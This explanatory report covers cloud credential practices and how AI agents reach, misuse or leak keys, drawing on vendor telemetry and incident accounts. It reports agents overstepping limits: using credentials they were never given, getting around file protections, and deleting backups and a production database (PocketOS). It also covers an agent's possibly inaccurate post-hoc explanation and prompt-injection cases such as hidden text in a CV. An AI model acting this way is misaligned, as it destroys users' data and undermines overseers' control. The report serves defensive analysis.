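Part of the rise since 2023 may also come from a change in the sample. The 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* covered only customers of its cloud security product, and Datadog called the data "likely skewed toward the positive" because such companies tend to be more mature. From 2024 the sample also included customers of its monitoring and logging products, who may take less care with keys. The change cannot explain the growth after 2024, when the share kept rising on Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Datadog.

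### Keys created in the past year

The 2026 edition also reports that 43% of Amazon's IAM users, 41% of Google's service accounts and 66% of Microsoft's app registrations "have active keys created in the past year". Datadog leaves out users without an active key, and when a user has several, it counts only the oldest. So among Amazon users with an active key, 43% have an oldest key that is less than a year old, and the other 57% have one that is over a year old.

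The percentage of users with old keys depends heavily on which users are counted. In the first study of the series, Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), 60% of all IAM users had an active key older than 90 days. Among users with at least one active key, the share was 76%.

Datadog does not say which key it counts when a Google or Microsoft identity has several, so Google's 41% might include service accounts with both a new key and an old one. The other 59% have only older keys, so the share with a key over a year old is at least 59% at Google and, by the same reasoning, at least 34% at Microsoft. These figures can be compared with those in the 2024 edition, Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), and in a press release for the 2025 edition from Datadog (2025).

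| Identities with an active key | Key over one year old, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Key over three years old, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon IAM users | 60% | 59% | 57% | 30% |
| Google service accounts | 62% | 55% | At least 59% | 29% |
| Microsoft app registrations | 46% | 40% | At least 34% | About 13% |

Amazon's figure has barely changed in two years, and Google's fell and then rose again. Microsoft's has probably improved, though by less than the table suggests if many programs there have both old and new keys. At Amazon, more than half of the users with a key over a year old have one over three years old.

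Many of the old keys may have no purpose. In 2024, over half of the Amazon users with a key more than a year old had credentials that nobody had used for 90 days. A company could delete most of these without breaking anything, although the key for a program that runs once a year would also look unused. A thief can still use an unused key until someone deletes it. The 2026 edition still describes such keys as "pervasive, old, and unused" but gives no updated figure for how many are unused.

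### Software that releases software

Companies commonly use a deployment pipeline, an automated process that tests new code and installs it on their cloud systems. It usually needs broad permissions because it replaces running software. GitHub Actions, a popular pipeline service, can log in to a cloud with a static key the company has stored or with keyless authentication, in which GitHub signs a statement of the pipeline's identity.

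Datadog identifies GitHub Actions logins by the network addresses that GitHub lists for the service. On Amazon's cloud, it counts a login as keyless if the request is named "AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity" and mentions GitHub's token issuer, and as static if it uses an AKIA key. Datadog runs equivalent searches for the other two clouds. Each share below is of the organizations that use GitHub Actions with that cloud.

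| Cloud | Keyless only | Both | Static only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Microsoft Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The keyless-only share on Amazon's cloud was 37% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and it has grown by 17 points in two years. This is the fastest improvement in Datadog's records on credentials, about twice as fast as the fall in console passwords. Azure has the lowest keyless-only share, but 57% of its organizations have at least one keyless pipeline, compared with 35% at Google. Many Azure customers seem to have started moving to keyless login without finishing.

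The search misses pipelines that a company runs on its own machines, because their logins do not come from GitHub's addresses. It also counts organizations rather than pipelines.

A scan by the vendor TrustFix found keyless login to be much less common. *80% of GitHub Repos Still Use Static AWS Credentials in 2026* (TrustFix, 2026) examined 54,767 GitHub workflows that interact with AWS, taken from 10,000 public code collections. Workflows are the files that tell a pipeline what to do. Of these, 80.7% use static credentials and 19.2% use keyless login, whereas Datadog found some keyless login at 76% of organizations. TrustFix counted files, some of which may belong to hobby projects or no longer be in use, while Datadog counted paying customers whose pipelines logged in. Datadog's figures are the better guide to companies, but they do not show how many of a company's pipelines have moved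 to keyless login.

### Static keys for AI services

More than one in five organizations in Datadog's sample use a cloud-hosted AI inference service, which runs a model on the provider's machines and returns its output. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share using one rose from 17% to 23% at Google, from 13% to 21% at Amazon and from 11% to 16% at Microsoft. Although these services are new, the providers offer static keys as an easy way to start using them.

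Nearly half of the organizations that use Google's Gemini models use long-lived Gemini keys. Among organizations that use Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, 17% use long-lived Bedrock keys. On Azure, each new resource in Microsoft's Foundry service comes with static keys enabled by default, and 97% of Azure organizations keep that setting.

Azure's 97% is not comparable with Amazon's 17% because it counts companies whose keys exist and would work, even if all their programs log in another way. A key that nobody has copied into a program is less likely to leak, but a developer can start using it at any time. Datadog publishes its log searches for console logins and pipelines but not for these AI keys, so outsiders cannot check how it decided that a company "uses" one.

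Defaults can change practice quickly, as Azure file storage shows. Microsoft began blocking public access by default on storage accounts created after November 2023, and the share of storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. Datadog's 2024 edition attributes such improvements partly to the new default. If Microsoft created Foundry resources without active keys, the 97% would probably fall too.

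None of these figures measures how AI agents reach company data. A Gemini key lets a program send text to the model and get an answer. An agent built on that model needs a second credential to read a customer file from a storage service, and that credential could be a static key or a role.

### Tenable's records

Telemetry from Tenable, another security company, seems to show the opposite trend in old keys. Tenable (2026) reports that 65% of organizations have "forgotten" cloud credentials, which it defines as unused or unrotated keys tied to high-risk identities. Nuth (2026), who runs product marketing for Tenable's cloud business, puts the 2024 figure at 84.2% in *The State of Cloud and AI Security in 2026*. Tenable (2026) says most of its data comes from April to October 2025, so it is about a year older than Datadog's.

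Both sets of records can be right, because Tenable counts companies with at least one bad key on a powerful identity, while Datadog counts all identities with keys, including those with few permissions. A company that deletes only its administrators' old keys no longer counts toward Tenable's 65%, but Datadog's figures hardly change. Companies may therefore be dealing with their most dangerous keys first. Tenable's figure could also have fallen because its customers changed, and Tenable does not say in its summaries how old a key must be to count as unrotated.

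Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) also covers permissions, which Datadog's figures on keys and logins do not. It found critical excessive permissions in 52% of non-human identities and 37% of human ones. Over a third of those non-human identities were inactive. At 18% of organizations, Amazon's AI services could take on a role with excessive permissions. Roles use short-lived credentials, so a company could do well on Datadog's measures and still have roles with excessive permissions.

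### Agents, shared keys and missing companies

A CloudTrail entry does not show what kind of program was running, so an AI agent and a backup script that use the same type of key look alike, and Datadog does not separate them. Roles that companies create for Amazon's Bedrock agent service are an exception because their purpose is known. Tenable found that 70% of these roles were inactive. This suggests that many companies set up agents and then stopped using them, but it does not show how agents outside Bedrock log in.

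Many agents also work outside the systems these cloud records cover. The security company Nudge Security collects telemetry on agents that employees build inside office tools such as project trackers and sales databases. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that among the company's customers with at least one agent, the median had seven. These agents often use the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them, or a connection that a team shares, so even complete records would attribute much of their work to people.

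Sharing of credentials is equally hard to detect in CloudTrail. Use of one credential from different network addresses may be a sign of sharing, but programs on the same machine usually have the same address. Short-lived credentials can leave better evidence. Aidan Steele, an engineer quoted in Datadog's 2023 edition, says that companies can trace actions taken with these credentials to a specific run of a pipeline. The records are therefore least informative about the sharing of static keys, which is the practice that most needs measuring.

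All of Datadog's figures come from companies that pay for monitoring. In 2022 Datadog admitted that this biased its results, but said the sample was varied enough to represent AWS customers worldwide. A year later it said the sample probably had better security than average. If that is still true, static credentials are more common at other companies. Datadog also cannot see the keys in any accounts that customers leave unconnected, such as test accounts.

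### Where the records and the surveys meet

Cloud account records can be used to check what companies say about rotating keys. Datadog found that 57% of Amazon users with keys had one over a year old. This fits the low rotation rates in the SANS survey better than the Sophos survey, in which 72% of companies said they "rotate/audit" at least quarterly. Many of those companies are probably auditing rather than rotating. The comparison is loose because Datadog counts identities and the surveys count companies, so a few large companies with thousands of old keys could account for much of the 57%.

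The pipeline records show that 22% of organizations on Amazon's cloud and 52% on Azure have both static and keyless logins, so companies seem to add the new method before they remove the old one. This could also explain why 45% of companies in the Akeyless survey used both short-lived and persistent credentials for agents.

The records cannot be used to check the figure of 44% for companies that use or plan to use static API keys for agents. Datadog found that 46% of organizations have at least some static logins from pipelines to Amazon's cloud and that "nearly half" have long-lived Gemini keys. Neither number counts agents, so their closeness to 44% is a coincidence.

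## What changes when an AI agent holds the credential?

Suppose the program that reads one sales file every night has a key that also permits it to delete files. If the program is a fixed script, it only reads the file, so the extra permission does no harm unless someone steals the key or changes the script. An AI agent with the same key chooses its own steps. If someone asks it for a report on last month's sales and it can't save the report because the storage is full, it might delete some old files to make room.

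A company can find out what a script will do by reading it, but the only dependable list of what an agent might do is what its credentials permit.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents that write code and run commands go beyond a harmless request, using about 7,500 tests on four products. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another is a backup holding the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the backup. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. These rates are higher than ordinary work would produce, because the study kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a cautious one. However, people rarely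 spell out what an agent must leave alone.

### Credentials the agent was never given

A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs with the developer's own access. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that the agent can therefore read and use any login stored there. The laptop may hold many logins, including some for the outside tools and data that many agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that provide the connections, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Those keys and tokens are often stored in settings files, which may be on the same laptop.

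OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of its own models, describes an agent that an employee had asked to keep a job running on a remote machine. The job could not read its files in the cloud, so the agent searched hidden credential stores on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens to the remote machine and restarted the job. The employee had not authorized any of this. OpenAI found that this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, takes seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, although the company calls the absolute rates low. In a separate cybersecurity test that OpenAI described in August 2026, the same model reused a token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.

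In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to measure how often coding agents use a credential that belongs to someone else. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had a language model play the user from there. The agent had to upload its code, but the service rejected its credential, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. The rate must be higher among sessions where the agent saw the credential, since in some sessions it never ran a command that would have revealed it.

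These rates apply only when an agent is stuck and a usable credential is close by. If that happens in one session out of 50, and the agent takes the credential 3% of the time, a company that runs 10,000 sessions will have about six cases. That is rare, but a company that looks only at the credentials it issued to its agents will not expect any. A safer estimate of an agent's reach is:

*what the agent can do = everything that any credential within its reach allows*

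### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An outsider can also get an agent to misuse a credential that it holds legitimately. Security specialists have called a version of this problem the "confused deputy" since the 1980s. Suppose a company's reporting program can read every personnel file, and any employee may ask it for a report. If the program checks only its own permission to read a file, and not the employee's, an employee can learn a colleague's salary by requesting the right report. The program is the deputy, and it has used its authority on behalf of someone who had none. Developers can fix this by making the program check the requester's permissions.

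Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse an agent's access by placing instructions in text the agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the system can only give scores, the damage is one undeserved interview. But if it is an agent that can also open every applicant's file and send email, the hidden text could make it do those things too. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow.

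This deputy is harder to fix than the reporting program. Websites once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a database command. Developers solved it by sending commands and data separately. They can't do the same for a language model, because it receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

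Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. On OpenAI's test of attacks through search results and function calls, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91. But if the score is the share of attacks that fail, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times against GPT-5.6 Sol has about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI chose strong attacks for this test, so ordinary attacks should succeed less often.

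Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as content with no authority of its own gaining the user's authority. This can easily happen with an email inbox, which the agent has permission to read and anyone can write to. David C passes on a rule from two software developers that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would hold no credential for the personnel files. An expiry time is no substitute for the rule, because a misled agent acts while its credential is still valid.

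### When several agents share an account

In Lim and Neo's tests, one agent used a colleague's credential to open a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project, so the project showed the request as the colleague's work. The simulated user objected that this would notify the colleague's team and credit the wrong person, and asked whether the agent could close the request. The agent logged in as the colleague again to close it, so both actions were recorded under the colleague's name.

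When agents share a service account, the record doesn't make clear which agent acted, even if none of them has taken someone else's credential. Suppose twelve agents share an account and one starts sending customers the wrong invoices. Disabling the account would also stop the other eleven, one of which may be taking payments. A manager might reasonably want to find the faulty agent first, but it could be any of the twelve, and wrong invoices would keep going out during the search.

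The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) calls revoking tokens and shutting down an agent's machine "blunt and reactive" because both stop the activity but leave the agent's permissions unchanged, so the same thing can happen again when the company switches the agent back on.

Separate accounts solve the attribution problem only if each agent uses its own. In Lim and Neo's example, the agent had its user's credential, but the record was still wrong because the agent could also read someone else's.

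### Faster than anyone can step in

According to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. At that rate, someone who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files.

A script can delete files as quickly as an agent, but its developer can test it on a copy of the files first and then run the same script on the real ones. An agent may compose a command seconds before running it, so the developer can't test that command beforehand. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), a notice to the cloud provider's customers, says that agents, unlike people, don't hesitate before a bad command.

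A refusal slows an agent less than it would a person. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the agent needed to change a file that someone had protected against changes. Each of the three models tried to get around the protection in at least 87 of 100 sessions, and one agent tried six ways. People may therefore not have time to step in after a request is refused.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote a day later, when the data still seemed lost.

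On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, an agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a mismatch in some credentials and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

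The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other action in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, Railway's API required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

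More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It eventually did, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 message reporting the recovery. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that Railway restored the data "within an hour", but given Crane's timeline, that hour must have started long after the deletion. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps off-site backups for disasters. PocketOS's backups were still available, although the deletion had made them look unavailable.

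Railway confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on a developer's machine, that the token covered the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it. Crane is the source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure. Crane was angry with Cursor and Railway when writing about the incident and had already contacted lawyers, while Railway had a reputation to protect. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token.

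The agent's reason for deleting the volume has the weakest support. When Crane asked for one afterward, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its safety rules. Crane treats this as a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation after the event, and it can sound right without giving the real cause. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. A wrong guess about staging fits the other facts, but the agent's statement is not independent evidence for it.

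Anthropic's tests would not have given PocketOS a clear warning. In more than 100 coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than the previous model about destructive commands, including ones that wipe data volumes. In another set of tests, the model used ordinary programs through their windows and menus to attempt tasks that Anthropic had made impossible to complete as intended. It frequently worked around the obstacle without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this. PocketOS's agent was writing code and had also run into an obstacle, so either result could have seemed to apply.

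### Which change would have prevented it?

A shorter token lifetime probably would have helped. If the token had expired an hour after the domain work, it would most likely have been useless when the agent found it. Short lifetimes protect against leftover credentials like this one. They would not have helped if the agent had been using a valid token with the same permissions for its own task.

A token that could only change domains would not have let the agent delete a volume. Crane complains that Railway offers no such token and that every token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that Railway's design failed to make the right choice obvious. These tokens work only in one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but as Abdelwahab describes them, they don't limit which actions the agent can take. If the domains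 belonged to the live service, the agent needed a token that worked in production, and even the narrowest of these might have let it delete the production volume. Railway also offers OAuth with finer permissions, but designed it for outside applications.

Keeping the token out of files the agent could read would also have prevented this deletion, unless the agent had found another token. PocketOS could, for example, have kept the token on a machine used only for managing domains. Storing backups apart from the database would have let Crane restore a recent copy instead of one three months old, though it would not have stopped the agent.

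If the API had asked only for a second request as confirmation, the agent could have sent that too. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message. Qu and colleagues offer some evidence that asking a person helps. In their tests, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in the three more permissive products. For the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The products also differ in other ways, so asking the user may not explain the whole gap. People who approve dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them.

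Railway chose to add a delay, so its API now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo the deletion. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so this would have reduced a lost weekend to a short interruption. A delay works for deletion because the provider can keep the data, but the provider can't retrieve a file that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

PocketOS already had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. Such rules influence agents. When Lim and Neo added such a rule to their protected-file test, two of the three models stopped getting around the protection entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. *Agent Authenticator* lists safeguards that run inside the agent as a separate class of failure, because whatever misleads the agent can also defeat the safeguard.

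Limiting the token to domain changes is the most reliable of these measures, since it would have worked without a careful agent, a watchful person or good timing. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a study of security gaps in coding agents, lists recurring patterns that include two present at PocketOS: agents that can read credentials broader than their task needs, and development sessions that can reach production systems. For all of these patterns, it also favors changing what the agent is authorized to do, and it describes software updates as rarely sufficient.

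### A three-year key and a 15-minute token

Suppose a company keeps its files in 400 folders in one cloud account. One way to compare credentials is to multiply the time each one works by the number of folders it opens:

*exposure = hours valid × folders reachable*

A key that works for three years is valid for 26,280 hours (3 × 365 × 24), about 105,000 times as long as a 15-minute token.

| Credential | Hours valid | Folders reachable | Exposure in folder-hours |
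|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year key for the whole account | 26,280 | 400 | 10,512,000 |
| Three-year key for one folder | 26,280 | 1 | 26,280 |
| 15-minute token for the whole account | 0.25 | 400 | 100 |
| 15-minute token for one folder | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The account-wide key has about 42 million times the exposure of the single-folder token, mostly because it lasts about 105,000 times as long. It also covers 400 times as many folders. An agent on an eight-hour job would need 32 of the 15-minute tokens in a row, but its total exposure would still be only 8 folder-hours.

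The two middle rows show where this measure goes wrong for agents. By this measure, the 15-minute token for the whole account is about 260 times safer than the three-year key for one folder. That comparison is fair if the danger is a thief who finds an old copy months later, because the token will have expired. But if the danger is an agent making a bad choice while it works, the agent could use the token's 15 minutes to delete 100 folders at nine seconds each, or roughly 400,000 files at the speed in Fadilpašić's report. With the three-year key, it could never delete more than one folder.

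Most companies need to guard against both stolen keys and harmful actions by their own agents. Shortening the lifetime of keys helps most against theft, while limiting what each key can access helps most against harm from agents.

### Are these just old problems?

A sceptic could explain the PocketOS incident without mentioning AI. Someone left a powerful token in a file, the provider let one request destroy a database, and the customer had no recent backup available. A tired developer or a faulty script could have done the same damage. Surapani and colleagues concede that "no individual principle here is new" in their proposals for controlling agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance makes the same concession.

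The objection is right about the remedies. Narrow scope, separate accounts, short lifetimes and undo windows are all older than language models, and each would have helped in at least one of the cases above. The claim that AI only speeds the problems up is less convincing. A company could fully fix a reporting program that could be tricked into misusing its access, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Companies could also leave excessive permissions on a script's key for years with little harm, because the script never used them.

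People also borrow colleagues' logins, fall for tricks and delete the wrong thing. In this respect an agent is more like an employee than a script, and providers have long built protections for employees. Before April 2026, someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Railway's API had no such delay, because it was used mostly by deployment scripts, whose developers expected commands to take effect at once. PocketOS's agent used the API to make the kind of mistake that the website's delay was meant to catch.

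## How do these credentials leak, and what have attackers done with them?

The PocketOS agent found its token in a file on a developer's machine. Developers sometimes publish such files by accident, and attackers break into machines to collect them. The leaks are better documented than the attacks that follow, because anyone can search public code, while companies decide how much to disclose about a break-in.

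### Keys in public code

GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, keeps each project's history as a series of commits, which are saved sets of changes. If a developer commits a file containing a key and deletes the key the next day, the key usually remains visible in the earlier version. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, scans public commits for them. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new "secrets" in 2025, meaning credentials written directly into code or settings files. That was 34% more than in 2024 and the largest yearly increase GitGuardian has recorded.

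Leaked secrets increased in 2025 mostly because more people published more code. Public commits rose by 43% and developers by 33%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6% and secrets per developer hardly changed. GitGuardian (2026) says in a press release for the study that software is growing quickly but "leaked secrets are growing faster". This is right over several years, at least relative to the number of developers, because leaked secrets have risen by 152% since 2021 and active developers by 98%.

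About 1.28 million of the secrets were for AI services, up 81% from 2024. They made up about 4.5% of the total and about 8% of the year's increase. Better detection may explain some of the rise, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors for particular kinds of credential in 2025, including many for AI services. But it also reprocessed its data back to 2021 to keep the years comparable, which may have removed some or all of this effect.

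GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files, and 2,117 (8.8%) of them worked when it tested them. The true share may be higher, because GitGuardian can't test every kind of credential. These files matter despite the small numbers because they often hold the credentials that agents use to reach company data. A thief with a stolen model key can run the model at the owner's expense, whereas some of the MCP files included database logins with passwords.

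GitGuardian partly blames the official setup guides for popular MCP servers, which show the user putting an API key straight into the settings file. Some users then publish that file with the rest of their project. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became GitHub's fastest-growing project in January 2026, exposed secrets in a similar way. Within days, GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that these users had made public. One token gave access to all of a healthcare company's corporate documents.

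Companies are less careful with code they keep private. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories (stored code projects) it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025, the credential was only in a tool such as Slack, where people send each other keys while fixing urgent problems, rather than in code. An outsider has to break in to find these credentials, but an employee's agent that can search the company's code and messages may already have access to them.

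### Do AI coding tools cause leaks?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to its commit messages crediting itself as co-author. GitGuardian used that line to identify Claude Code's commits, and found that 3.2% of them leaked a credential in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

Commit length could explain nearly all of this gap. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as other commits. If every line has the same small chance of containing a key, a commit twice as long is about twice as likely to leak one, which would raise the leak rate from 1.5% to 3.0%.

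The people and projects probably differ too. Someone building a first app with Claude Code may connect it to a database, a payment service and a model provider, each of which needs a key, while an experienced developer correcting a spelling mistake in an old project needs none. GitGuardian's comparison doesn't adjust for who wrote the code or what it was for. The 1.5% figure also covers all public commits, including those written with other AI tools, so the comparison isn't between code written with AI and code written without it.

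Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 in December, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian links the drop to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But the users changed too, since Claude Code went from 22 commits in January to 2.16 million in December. GitGuardian reports in one passage that the difference in commit length had also disappeared by then, but in another that Claude Code's commits "remain consistently larger".

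The yearly figure of 3.2% doesn't fit these monthly rates. The highest monthly rate is 31 per 1,000, or 3.1%, and the yearly average can't exceed that. December had more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits and a rate of only 13 per 1,000, so the yearly average should be about 2.6% at most. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it may have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently.

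In a post about the study, GitGuardian warns that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because a developer still decides what to publish. The company is less careful in its press release, which lists the same figure under a heading about AI assistants "amplifying risk". To find out whether the tool causes leaks, researchers would have to give similar developers the same tasks with and without it.

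Even if Claude Code caused the whole gap, the effect on the total would be small. Its commits contained 0.9% of the year's 28.65 million leaked secrets. At the ordinary rate they would have contained about 0.4%, or roughly 140,000 fewer secrets. AI tools probably add more leaks by helping people publish more code and connect it to more services.

### Leaked keys that still work

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked in 2022 and that it had confirmed as working at the time. More than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier, so only about one in twelve of the remaining credentials stopped working during 2025. At that pace, it would take nearly eight years for the number that still work to halve.

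GitGuardian's heading "64% of secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid" is too broad, because the company retested only the secrets it had confirmed as working. It gives no sample size. Some of the 36% that no longer work may have been short-lived credentials that expired without anyone revoking them. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of valid secrets, such as keys to test accounts, have an inherently low impact.

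Ignorance can only partly explain why owners leave leaked keys working. When GitGuardian finds a secret in a commit, it emails whoever made the commit, and it sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. In a separate project with Google, it sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about leaked private keys, which are used to prove a website's identity. Fewer than 10% responded.

Companies are more likely afraid of breaking something, as with the old keys in Datadog's records. GitGuardian also suggests this explanation. A company may have copied one key into its pipeline, several code projects and a supplier's system, and it must replace every copy before it can safely disable the key.

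Some companies remove a leaked file but leave the key in it active. GitGuardian found this at several companies that had left internal code servers or software images open to the internet. The companies closed public access, but the credentials still worked for anyone who had already copied them.

### How Shai-Hulud collected credentials

Shai-Hulud is malware that spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages that developers build into their own programs. It spread in two main waves, in September and November 2025. The attackers hid it in packages that people already trusted. When a developer's computer or a deployment pipeline installed one, the malware searched the machine for credentials, including keys for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If it found an npm login, it used that to infect the victim's own packages, so it spread without further help.

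In the second wave, the malware used victims' stolen tokens to create new GitHub repositories, then uploaded what it had found to them. Many of these repositories were public, so other thieves and researchers could read them. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

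Deployment pipelines accounted for 59% of the machines, although GitGuardian treats these figures as showing what developers keep on their computers. Pipelines have broad permissions, so a key from one may be more useful to a thief than a key from a laptop. GitHub tokens made up about 28% of the working secrets. GitGuardian gives no count of the cloud keys, so the harm to cloud accounts is hard to estimate.

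Shai-Hulud could compromise a company that installed an infected package on a machine that stored credentials, even if the company had never published a key. Coding agents run on the same kind of machine.

### Attacks on agents' credentials

The largest known theft of an AI agent's credentials took place in August 2025. The agent was Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft that talks to visitors on company websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, using OAuth tokens that Drift held on their behalf.

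According to Salesloft's investigation, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Google found that the intruder used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce between August 8 and at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Google counted more than 700 organizations as potentially affected, including security companies such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Tenable.

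The thief then searched the copied data for more credentials, including passwords and Amazon access keys. Customer records contain these because people sometimes paste them into support requests. Cloudflare searched its own stolen records and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse.

The attack did not involve Drift's language model. The stolen tokens were bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, so the thief could use them without the agent. The same theft could have happened to any software that stored tokens for hundreds of companies. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have helped much if the thief also had the refresh tokens that renew them. Okta's stolen token failed because Okta allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses.

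Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes other cases like Drift's, in which attackers took tokens from outside software suppliers for "large-scale, silent data exfiltration". Companies that run MCP servers for others can hold just as many credentials as Drift did. GitGuardian found a flaw in one, Smithery, that would have let an attacker control more than 3,000 hosted servers and read the keys of thousands of customers.

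Other thieves target software used with agents. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI providers, so it often holds keys for several of them. Riley's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the group has since published infected copies of MCP servers and concealed files in the folders where coding agents keep their settings. The group either sells the stolen data or works with extortion gangs, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* also identifies TeamPCP as the maker of Shai-Hulud.

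### Attacks carried out by agents

Attackers also use their own agents to steal credentials, and can do so even if the victim uses none. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an early example, in which attackers had Claude Code carry out most steps of their intrusions, including collecting credentials.

Later that month an attacker found Amazon keys in a storage bucket that a company had left public. The attacker had full control of the company's account within eight minutes and went on to use 19 identities in it. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* reports that the security company Sysdig, which observed the attack, saw strong evidence of AI assistance.

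In July 2026, Sygnia, an Israeli company that investigates break-ins, published a case in which one key led to many others. Sygnia found that a lone attacker had obtained an access key to an Amazon account through a weakness in an internet-facing application. Using AI agents or similar tools to work on several tasks at once, the attacker collected passwords and keys from storage buckets, application databases and the two Amazon services for storing secrets. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports that the attacker also copied databases, created new users and access keys, and shut down some of the victim's services to show what was possible. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says that the attacker successfully extorted the victim.

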